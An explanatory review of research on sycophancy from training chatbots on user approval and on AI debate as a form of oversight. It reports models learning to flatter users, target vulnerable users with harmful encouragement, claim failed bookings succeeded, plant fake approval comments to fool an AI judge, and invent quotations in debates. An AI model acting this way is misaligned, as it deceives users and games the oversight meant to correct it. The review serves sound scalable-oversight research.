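The finding most likely to apply to raters is that people struggle to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones in a fluent, fact-filled text. A rater with a few minutes can check only some of the claims in a long answer. Raters probably also get too little feedback. Developers use human ratings mostly where they have no answer key, so they often can't tell raters which of their verdicts were wrong. In this respect, raters are closer to the students who saw no correct answers, and who trusted a model that was always wrong as much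 as one that was always right.

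## What happened in deployed chatbots trained on user feedback

Many chatbots let people rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some companies train on those ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI added these ratings to the reward for a new version of ChatGPT's main model, then withdrew that version within days.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night, the company tried to reduce the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

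In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. ChatGPT's training combined several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse.

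Adding a second signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction one point above a flattering answer, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points above the correction. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight and the primary signal has the rest, the correction scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the thumbs signal has 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. OpenAI did not give its actual weights in either account.

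OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report training a version with every change except the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much those ratings contributed. The chatbot's memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Approval as a release test

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals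 from users. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how specific the internal warnings were. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, a technology news site, relays a New York Times report that the team responsible for the model's tone had found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The report also says the version won the A/B tests because users came back more often. If the Times is right, OpenAI overrode a specific warning about sycophancy.

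In either case, the A/B test was a poor check on the new reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should earn more of them in a test, whether its answers have improved or it has become better at pleasing people. Releasing whichever version users like best also optimizes for their approval, as Meta's private testing on Chatbot Arena did, even if the company never trains on the ratings.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. These changes give the company evidence other than user approval. It also planned to base training more on long-term user satisfaction, but this is less clearly an improvement because people can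 remain satisfied with a model that misleads them.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Several months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model might learn from this kind of rating. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards the best-rated answers and away from the worst-rated, then repeated this with the new model. Their training method, KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), needs only a good or bad label for each answer instead of a comparison between two.

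In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. The model began to do so within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then had only some users reward encouragement, and described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held without the word "gullible" or a similar description, as long as the model had some way to tell the users apart.

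Reinforcement learning can raise the reward separately for each kind of conversation, so the other 98% of users don't protect the 2%. Their conversations also make the harmful advice harder to find. Even if the model gave such advice to every user in the 2%, someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of it. Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either, because the model trained with 2% of users rewarding encouragement scored about the same as the original.

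The researchers tried to prevent the behaviour by having an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before the model trained on them. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the veto worked best in every setting. In the therapy setting, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to give harmful advice from borderline conversations that passed. Mixing in standard safety data barely changed the model's behaviour in that setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those scores could have concluded that the problem was solved.

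These results depend on whether real users would give such ratings. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harmful advice, and they acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, since a small minority of such users is enough for a model to learn the behavior. Annotators are less exposed to targeting because a model usually has no information about who will rate its answer, whereas a chatbot may have information about a user's history, mood and opinions.

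### Reporting a failed task as finished

In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, users asked an assistant to book something, such as a flight, but its booking tool returned an error. Users could not see the tool's output, and they tended to give a bad rating when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often told users that the booking had succeeded. At other times it acted as if it had not yet tried to book, for example by asking for more details, or it tried to talk the user out of the trip.

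Like the software installer in Lang and colleagues' theory, the assistant gained by hiding errors. But the rater in that theory suspects a hidden failure, while these users believed an outright false statement. They also gave their ratings before they could find out at the airport that they had no ticket.

The AI veto stopped the assistant from claiming false success, but the assistant then learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This may be worse for the developer, because users eventually discover a false booking but may never learn that the tool failed if they decide to stay home.

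A developer can check an agent's claim that a booking went through against the tool's log, which is much easier than checking advice about a relationship. A reward based on the log would not reward false reports of success, but it might still reward dropping the task unless it also counted unfinished bookings as failures. The simulation can't be used to estimate how often deployed agents misreport their work, because its booking tool was designed to fail and its simulated users were designed to penalize agents for admitting the failure.

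### Training on real users' heart reactions

Williams and colleagues did not repeat their experiment with real people, which would have been expensive and might have been unethical. Meta has since trained models on real users' reactions, but its aim was to improve its chatbot, and it did not look for targeting. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart, or "Love", reactions that people can add to the Meta AI chatbot's messages. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then combined it with two reward models trained on annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

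Researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to Love reactions, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
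| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues found that the model version with the largest increase in Love reactions, 28%, lost 16% on the helpfulness score. Safety scores fell for both versions trained on Love reactions. These results don't support the claim in their introduction that the models maintained helpfulness and safety.

The model learned to say goodbye because people often add a heart as a conversation ends, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as average to have one. The most heavily optimized model sometimes said goodbye after every message, including gibberish. A user would notice this at once, as readers noticed when a GPT model turned every story into a wedding. More generally, the tone became more cheerful. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

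Unlike the GPT-4o case, this experiment isolates the effect of training on user approval, because the versions differed only in their reward and users were assigned at random. It shows that such training can raise approval while lowering another measure of quality. However, the helpfulness score came from a reward model, and the researchers did not measure how often users accepted false answers. They found that the Love reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so it would have done little to discourage a warm but false answer.

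Meta's results also show why a company might trust approval as a release test. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions in A/B tests. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block releases that users would like less, together with separate checks on facts and safety.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

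Cheng, Lee and colleagues published the largest comparison of chatbots' advice with people's, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, in *Science* in March 2026. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful actions. For most of the answers, an AI judge decided whether the chatbot had endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

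The paper's headline finding is that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", a figure repeated in Stanford University's press release, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). The figure is in percentage points, so the gap is much larger than a 49% relative increase, which would raise a human rate of 39% to only 58%. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people responding to the advice requests endorsed the user's action in 39% of answers that took a clear position. The 11 models did so in 87% on average, which is 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate.

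On the Reddit posts, models took the user's side 51% of the time. The human rate was 0% because the researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so a percentage increase over the human rate would be meaningless. Averaging the gaps of 48 and 51 percentage points gives roughly the published 49. The statements about harmful actions had no human baseline, but models endorsed 47% of those on which they took a clear position.

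The 48-point gap also leaves out most of the answers, because about 70% of both people's and models' answers endorsed the action only by implication or took no position. Across all answers in the preprint's data, models explicitly endorsed the action about 25% of the time and people 12%. Models explicitly rejected it 3% of the time and people 19%. So the difference comes as much from models rejecting the action less often as from their endorsing it more often. The people were also an unusual group, since their answers were mostly top-voted replies on Reddit, where strangers may be blunter than friends.

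These comparisons don't show that training on user ratings caused the difference, because the companies trained their models in different ways and the researchers did not test versions from before and after training. The GPT-4o they tested dates from November 2024, five months before the sycophantic update, and it already endorsed users in 91% of the advice answers that took a clear position. So the update can't have created the tendency, though it may have made it stronger or more obvious.

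### Why users trusted the model that agreed

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to either support or condemn what they had done. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the supportive replies than with the critical ones, on scales of about seven points.

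| | Imagined dispute, varying tone | Imagined dispute, varying stated source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
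| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the imagined disputes, people gave higher ratings to advice that contradicted the forum's verdict, and trusted its source more. Training on these ratings would reinforce that kind of advice. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI system lowered their trust in the reply but did not make it less influential, so labelling AI advice is probably a weak defence.

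People were also more willing to return to the model that agreed with them. This is a problem for OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction, at least if the company measures satisfaction by whether people come back. If the Times report is accurate, users also returned more often with the sycophantic update.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of each difference may therefore come from criticism lowering people's ratings rather than support raising them. For the live chats, the researchers instructed the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and people might have preferred a tactful critic to both versions. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts for these chats, with no independent verdict, so greater confidence there was not necessarily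 a mistake.

It is also unclear whether people noticed that the model was taking their side. Stanford University reports that participants called both models objective at the same rate and suggests that they couldn't tell the difference. But in Cheng and colleagues' preprint, this evidence came from participants' written reflections, and only 7% and 8% of the reflections on the two models mentioned objectivity at all.

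### Thumbs-up ratings on harmful conversations

The same pattern appears in ratings from Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to analyse 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations without reading the users' messages themselves. They looked for conversations that could distort the user's view of reality, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

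In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users thanked Claude for confirming a conspiracy theory and then acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. Most of them continued to believe the theory. Others sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and said they immediately regretted it. A thumbs-up given before the message was sent would not have reflected that regret. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the riskier reply.

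Conversations with moderate or severe risk appeared to become more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to those models. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust the chatbot with more personal problems. To separate these explanations, a company would have to randomly assign users to models that differ only in their reward, as Meta did, and then check whether the answers users approved of were true.

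## Debate before human judges

The users in these studies heard from one adviser at a time, and nobody pointed out what it got wrong or left out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed adding a second AI system to do this. In *AI safety via debate*, two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which is right. Only the winner is rewarded, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

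In one of the paper's examples, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and a user who heard nothing else would probably accept this. In a debate, the second can reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

### Why lying might be a losing strategy

*AI safety via debate* assumes that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. If so, debate would train both systems towards honesty, because a debater that lied would usually lose. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) describes the hope more formally, which is that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game. In a Nash equilibrium, neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy.

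Debate could also let judges settle questions too large for them to check in full. Suppose a debater gives a false total for a list of 1,024 numbers. The opponent asks for the totals of the two halves. These have to add up to the false total, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent asks the debater to split that half the same way. After ten splits, the debaters disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check ten additions and look up that number, while a judge with a single adviser would have to add up the whole list or trust the total.

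Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. But people may get even the quick checks wrong, and real debaters don't play perfectly. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) proposed judging a debate's rules by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. Even in their simple mathematical debates, debaters had reasons to confuse the judge or stall.

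### Errors that neither debater can find

In the list example, the honest debater can always tell which half is wrong. Beth Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people to look for cases where this fails. In the method described in their early report, *Writeup*, one expert honestly defends the correct answer, another defends a clearly worse one, and the researchers look for a dishonest strategy that reliably wins. In 2020 they described such a strategy, which they called obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater gives a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate.

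Suppose the debate is about whether a 1,000-digit number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime and supports this with 1,000 smaller claims, each that the number has no factor in a particular range. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but no known method could identify which one in a reasonable time. If the honest debater picks a range at random, it has one chance in 1,000 of finding the false claim.

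The honest debater could tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument with 1,000 steps, so the judge learns nothing from the objection. In this example, the honest debater could show the judge the quick test instead. On other questions, it may know the answer from long experience and have no short proof.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover can challenge an estimate it thinks is wrong, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

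The estimator could give each of the 1,000 claims about factors a 99.9% chance of being true. If the doubts are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right ($0.999^{1000}$). The prover can't easily win a challenge, because it doesn't know which range contains the factor either.

A dishonest estimator could use the same tactic against a true claim. Even if all 1,000 steps were correct, it could rate each at 99.9%, and the prover could correct any one estimate by only 0.1 percentage points. The method therefore requires stability, meaning that a true claim must have an argument whose conclusion holds despite small changes in the estimates. An argument with several independent lines of evidence can be stable, but one that fails if any step fails is not.

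In a comment on the method, Irving adds that the argument has to be compact and that the prover has to be able to answer the smaller claims correctly. The debaters also need the same problem-solving methods, which in practice means the same model or two similar ones. Under these conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. It is unclear how many questions developers care about have stable arguments. The UK AI Security Institute has asked researchers to test the newer rules, since the main experiments used rules closer to the 2018 proposal.

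### Early experiments with hidden passages

The first studies with human judges used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages that Wen and colleagues later used to train their reading model. In two experiments in 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave people who had not read the full passage arguments for a right and a wrong answer. The arguments did not make them more accurate, whether there was one round or two. Extracts from the passage did help in the one-round study, which suggests that readers needed evidence more than argument.

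*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used longer debates. Only the debaters could read the passage, and they could show the judge short quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which a single expert argued for an answer that was right half the time. Most debaters were people, and the rest were AI systems, which argued less skilfully. More skilled debaters made judges more accurate, whereas in consultancy a more skilled expert made them less accurate.

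In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found the same pattern when they made AI systems more persuasive, for example by choosing the best of 16 drafts. Human judges reached 88% accuracy after debates, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor any arguments. A more persuasive consultant argues better for whichever answer it is assigned, including a wrong one. In a debate, both sides become more persuasive, and the honest side has better evidence.

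This is the most encouraging result for debate, because ordinary approval training resembles consultancy. But the hidden passage probably accounts for part of it. Judges who couldn't read the story could learn a lot from a well-chosen quotation, especially one they could verify. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that experiments have often used judges who lacked the decisive evidence. Raters of AI answers often have the evidence but lack the time or skill to use it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that, with AI judges and no hidden text, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

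### Judges who already have a view

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true, such as one about how well homemade masks block the virus. GPT-4o argued both sides in debates and one randomly chosen side in consultancies, and could cite scientific sources. Judges could ask questions over three rounds, and gave a verdict before and after.

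| | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 64.2% → 71.1% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Consultant agreed with the judge's first answer | 61.3% → 59.5% | 58.8% → 63.2% |
| Consultant disagreed | 65.5% → 52.6% | 59.8% → 65.4% |

Mainstream judges lost almost 13 points of accuracy when the consultant disagreed with them. Much of this fall came from the study's design. These judges were usually right at first, so the consultant was wrong in 76 of the 116 sessions where it disagreed. It talked them out of 60.5% of their right answers and 77.5% of their wrong ones. At those rates, a consultant who disagreed would have raised their average accuracy if it had been right in more than about 44% of these sessions, but it was right in only 34%.

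Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptical judges' final accuracy was 4.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but this difference could be due to chance. The study's 896 sessions came from only 68 people, so they provide less evidence than 896 independent sessions would.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on topics about which people hold weaker views. Each of the 507 participants judged one pair of statements about a technology, such as that a European fusion reactor had set an energy record or that it had never sustained a reaction. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words. Neither copy had access to a text that the judges lacked, although the model probably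 knew far more about the topics than they did.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, which implies that 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be a return towards the average. With groups of this size, chance could also explain the final gap of about nine points between debate and consultancy. A separate group watched a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology. They scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing.

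Carro and colleagues also arranged for about half the participants to begin with a true general belief about the technology and half with a false one. This let them measure how often debate corrected people and how often it misled them. But it also meant that many people started out wrong and could benefit from changing their minds, whereas raters who are usually right have more correct judgments that debate could overturn.

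In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate corrected about 43% of mainstream judges' wrong answers and overturned about 13% of their right ones. If those rates stayed the same, debate would lower accuracy for judges who were already right more than about 76% of the time. The rates would probably differ on questions that judges found easier, but a gain among judges who start near 50% accuracy may not carry over to those who start out more accurate.

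### Rhetoric that helps either side

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked whether a debater could win more verdicts by changing its style. They wrote debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both systems had the full story and were told not to invent facts. The 369 participants, who hadn't read the story, each judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents if they named the culprit.

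In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgment. They made the arguments longer, added jargon, used faulty logic, or relied on people's tendency to stick with the first information they hear. They applied each technique to the honest side in some debates and the dishonest side in others. Compared with a debate without manipulation, verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the side with the rewritten arguments (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side's chance of winning therefore differed by about 17 points depending on whether it or its opponent used the technique. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

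Liu and colleagues tested each rewritten debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Typical attempts at such rhetoric would therefore probably affect people less than the selected ones did. But a debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked on its judge, so the selection roughly imitates training. The study had no consultancy condition, so it can't show whether the same rhetoric would mislead people more without an opponent to answer it.

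The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This might mean recognising a trick helps people resist it, but Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may look harder for tricks in arguments they have already rejected. Speaking order appeared to have a larger effect than the manipulations. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the first pair may have been easier.

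These results are compatible with those of Carro and colleagues, who compared judgments before and after a debate and found that they moved towards the truth on average. Liu and colleagues compared debates with one another and found that style could move verdicts in either direction. An honest debater can benefit from the facts, while either side can benefit from rhetoric. Carro and colleagues' judges finished 7.6 points above chance, a margin that the 8.6-point effect would cancel if it carried over to their questions and only the dishonest side exploited it. Because the two studies used very different tasks, this shows only that the effects are of similar size.

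If both debaters learned the same tricks, the effects might cancel out. Khan and colleagues' more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but those judges could rely on verified quotations. A dishonest debater may also gain more from learning tricks, since the evidence is against it. Neither recent study trained its debaters to win, since Carro and colleagues used a model without further training and Liu and colleagues told theirs which techniques to use. Experiments that train debaters by reinforcement learning have used AI judges, so the effect of such training on human judges' accuracy is unknown.

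### Juries and shared mistakes

Debate reduces a large question to a small one, which also makes the judge's mistakes more dangerous. Suppose judges misread 1% of the entries in the list of 1,024 numbers, always in the same way. A dishonest debater that knows this can place its false claim in one of those ten or so entries. The opponent correctly traces the lie to that number, but the judge misreads it and rules for the liar. A judge who is right on 99% of small questions could still reach the wrong verdict in most of the debates that matter.

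Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call this judge hacking in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. As Carro and colleagues describe the paper, it shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and argues that diverse juries might reduce the risk. It also argues that a protocol has to work on the worst claims a debater could steer towards, which average accuracy doesn't measure. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also treats such errors as a weak point and outlines a partial remedy. UK AISI's *an alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the method's requirements.

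A jury helps only if its members make different mistakes. If each juror has a 30% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong 21.6% of the time and a majority of seven 12.6%. But if an argument fools each juror 70% of the time, adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and its error rate rises from 78.4% with three jurors to 87.4% with seven.

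*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI models as judges, gives a formula for how much the errors of a panel vary:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{K}\,\bigl[1 + (K-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Here K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, seven judges reduce the variance only as much as 1.75 independent judges would, and no panel could do better than two independent judges. In the study, the best panel of three AI models scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

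Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of human jury. When they combined individual verdicts and gave more weight to confident jurors, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Most of that gain came from the debate itself, because individual judges in the same experiments were right 61.3% of the time after the debate. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy, as verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time. UK AISI has suggested studying whether developers should weight human feedback by confidence during training.

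Discussion among jurors did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after they had talked it over. People who discussed the question with two AI systems improved from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

With AI jurors, discussion helped only when the panel was diverse. Panels of seven drawn from several models, with different invented backgrounds, improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Panels of seven copies of one model went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be chance. The researchers varied the models and backgrounds together, so they can't tell which helped. They had also given the jurors true or false beliefs about the subject beforehand. When most members of a panel of identical models had the same false belief, voting preserved the mistake, and increasing the panel from three to seven members did not correct it.

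## Training models by debate before a weaker AI judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but experiments with human judges have mostly tested whether it helps people reach a verdict. Training takes far more verdicts than people can easily supply. One short run in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* used 9,600 verdicts, one for each of 64 answers at each of 150 steps. Researchers who train models by debate have therefore used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward instead of a person.

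An AI judge also makes the results easier to measure. Researchers can freeze the judge, so any change in its accuracy during training comes from what it reads. They can also collect several verdicts from it on the same answer. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect developers to rely on AI judges anyway, because an agent's work on one task can run to millions of tokens. They think people would design the rules of the debate and audit the results.

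It is unclear whether people would make the same mistakes as a weaker AI judge. A person might see through a trick that fools a small model, or learn to recognise it after a few examples, which a frozen judge can't do, but might also miss an algebra slip that the model would catch. AI judges also differ from one another. When Carro and colleagues showed their debates to AI models, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models started out far more accurate than the human judges, so debate had less room to help them.

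### A generator and a critic with opposed rewards

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that solved 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it. The researchers used an answer key only to measure correctness, except in one comparison run where they trained the model directly on the key.

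In the debate runs, the same model wrote a solution as the generator and a short attack on that solution as the critic. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes that the answer was correct, and the critic received the rest. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the generator received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The baseline runs had no critic, so the judge read only the solution.

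Without a critic, the reward kept rising while correctness peaked and then fell. The judge's MCC, which measures how well its verdicts match the answer key, fell too. With a critic, MCC held steady for much longer, and correctness levelled off. Correctness peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for the run trained on the answer key. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the peak correctness lost by training on a judge instead of the key.

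The two-point gain is less certain than the difference in what happened after the peak. Kenton and colleagues pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs, but had only one run on the answer key. They also treated several answers to the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge overstates the certainty of their results. Debate's stability after the peak might be partly due to slower training. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the generator, so the model might have taken longer to start exploiting the judge. But slower training alone wouldn't explain a higher peak. When the researchers matched generators and critics from nearby stages of training, neither seemed to improve much after about 40% of the run.

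The baseline model used crude tricks. It inserted comments written as if by the judge or a critic, suggesting that someone had already approved the solution. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. The model also declared problems flawed and used authoritative language. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

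These tricks also transferred easily to new problems. The gap between reward on training and held-out problems was much smaller for models trained on the judge than for the model trained on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between problems, while mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a model could learn habits that it uses everywhere from even a small set of problems on which a judge is easy to fool.

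A better judge slows this process but doesn't stop it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* used no critic. The strongest judge it tested against both of its models went from accepting about 20% of wrong answers to about 50%, and the other judges ended up accepting between 76% and 99%. Most of these judges were larger than the model they were judging, so a judge can be fooled even when it isn't the weaker party.

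### The critic's tactics and the word limit

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. Kenton and colleagues describe it demanding in capital letters that the judge reject a solution for what it called catastrophic flaws.

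The paper accepts some of this by design. After training, developers keep only the generator's solutions and discard the critic, so the critic may argue dishonestly as long as the generator learns to solve problems correctly. The paper compares the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney.

This reasoning holds only while correct solutions still do better than wrong ones. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. Training doesn't favor correct solutions when the generator loses whatever it writes. Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse. The limit also stops the critic from explaining a subtle error at length. But Kenton and colleagues think that, without some such restriction, critics trained with current models and rules would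 probably learn to fool the judge.

The researchers also trained critics on the answer key against a frozen generator, to test whether the critic lacked skill or the judge failed to respond to sound critiques. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly became reasonably good at it, but progress was slow when the reward depended on bringing the judge to the right verdict. The model could therefore often tell whether a solution was right without being able to convince the judge.

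### A weaker judge and an extra rebuttal

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. The baseline hacked this judge even faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator answer the critic helped more. The generator trained with the weakened judge, a critique and a rebuttal was almost as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and a critique alone. The rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge, whose accuracy had held up without it.

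The debates themselves were less reassuring. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem. The generator's rebuttal used bold type, capital letters and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had read both sides.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the generator to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode the instruction, with or without a critic, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. They call this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive through training might be harder to correct than one merely told to deceive.

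### Why another team saw more judge hacking

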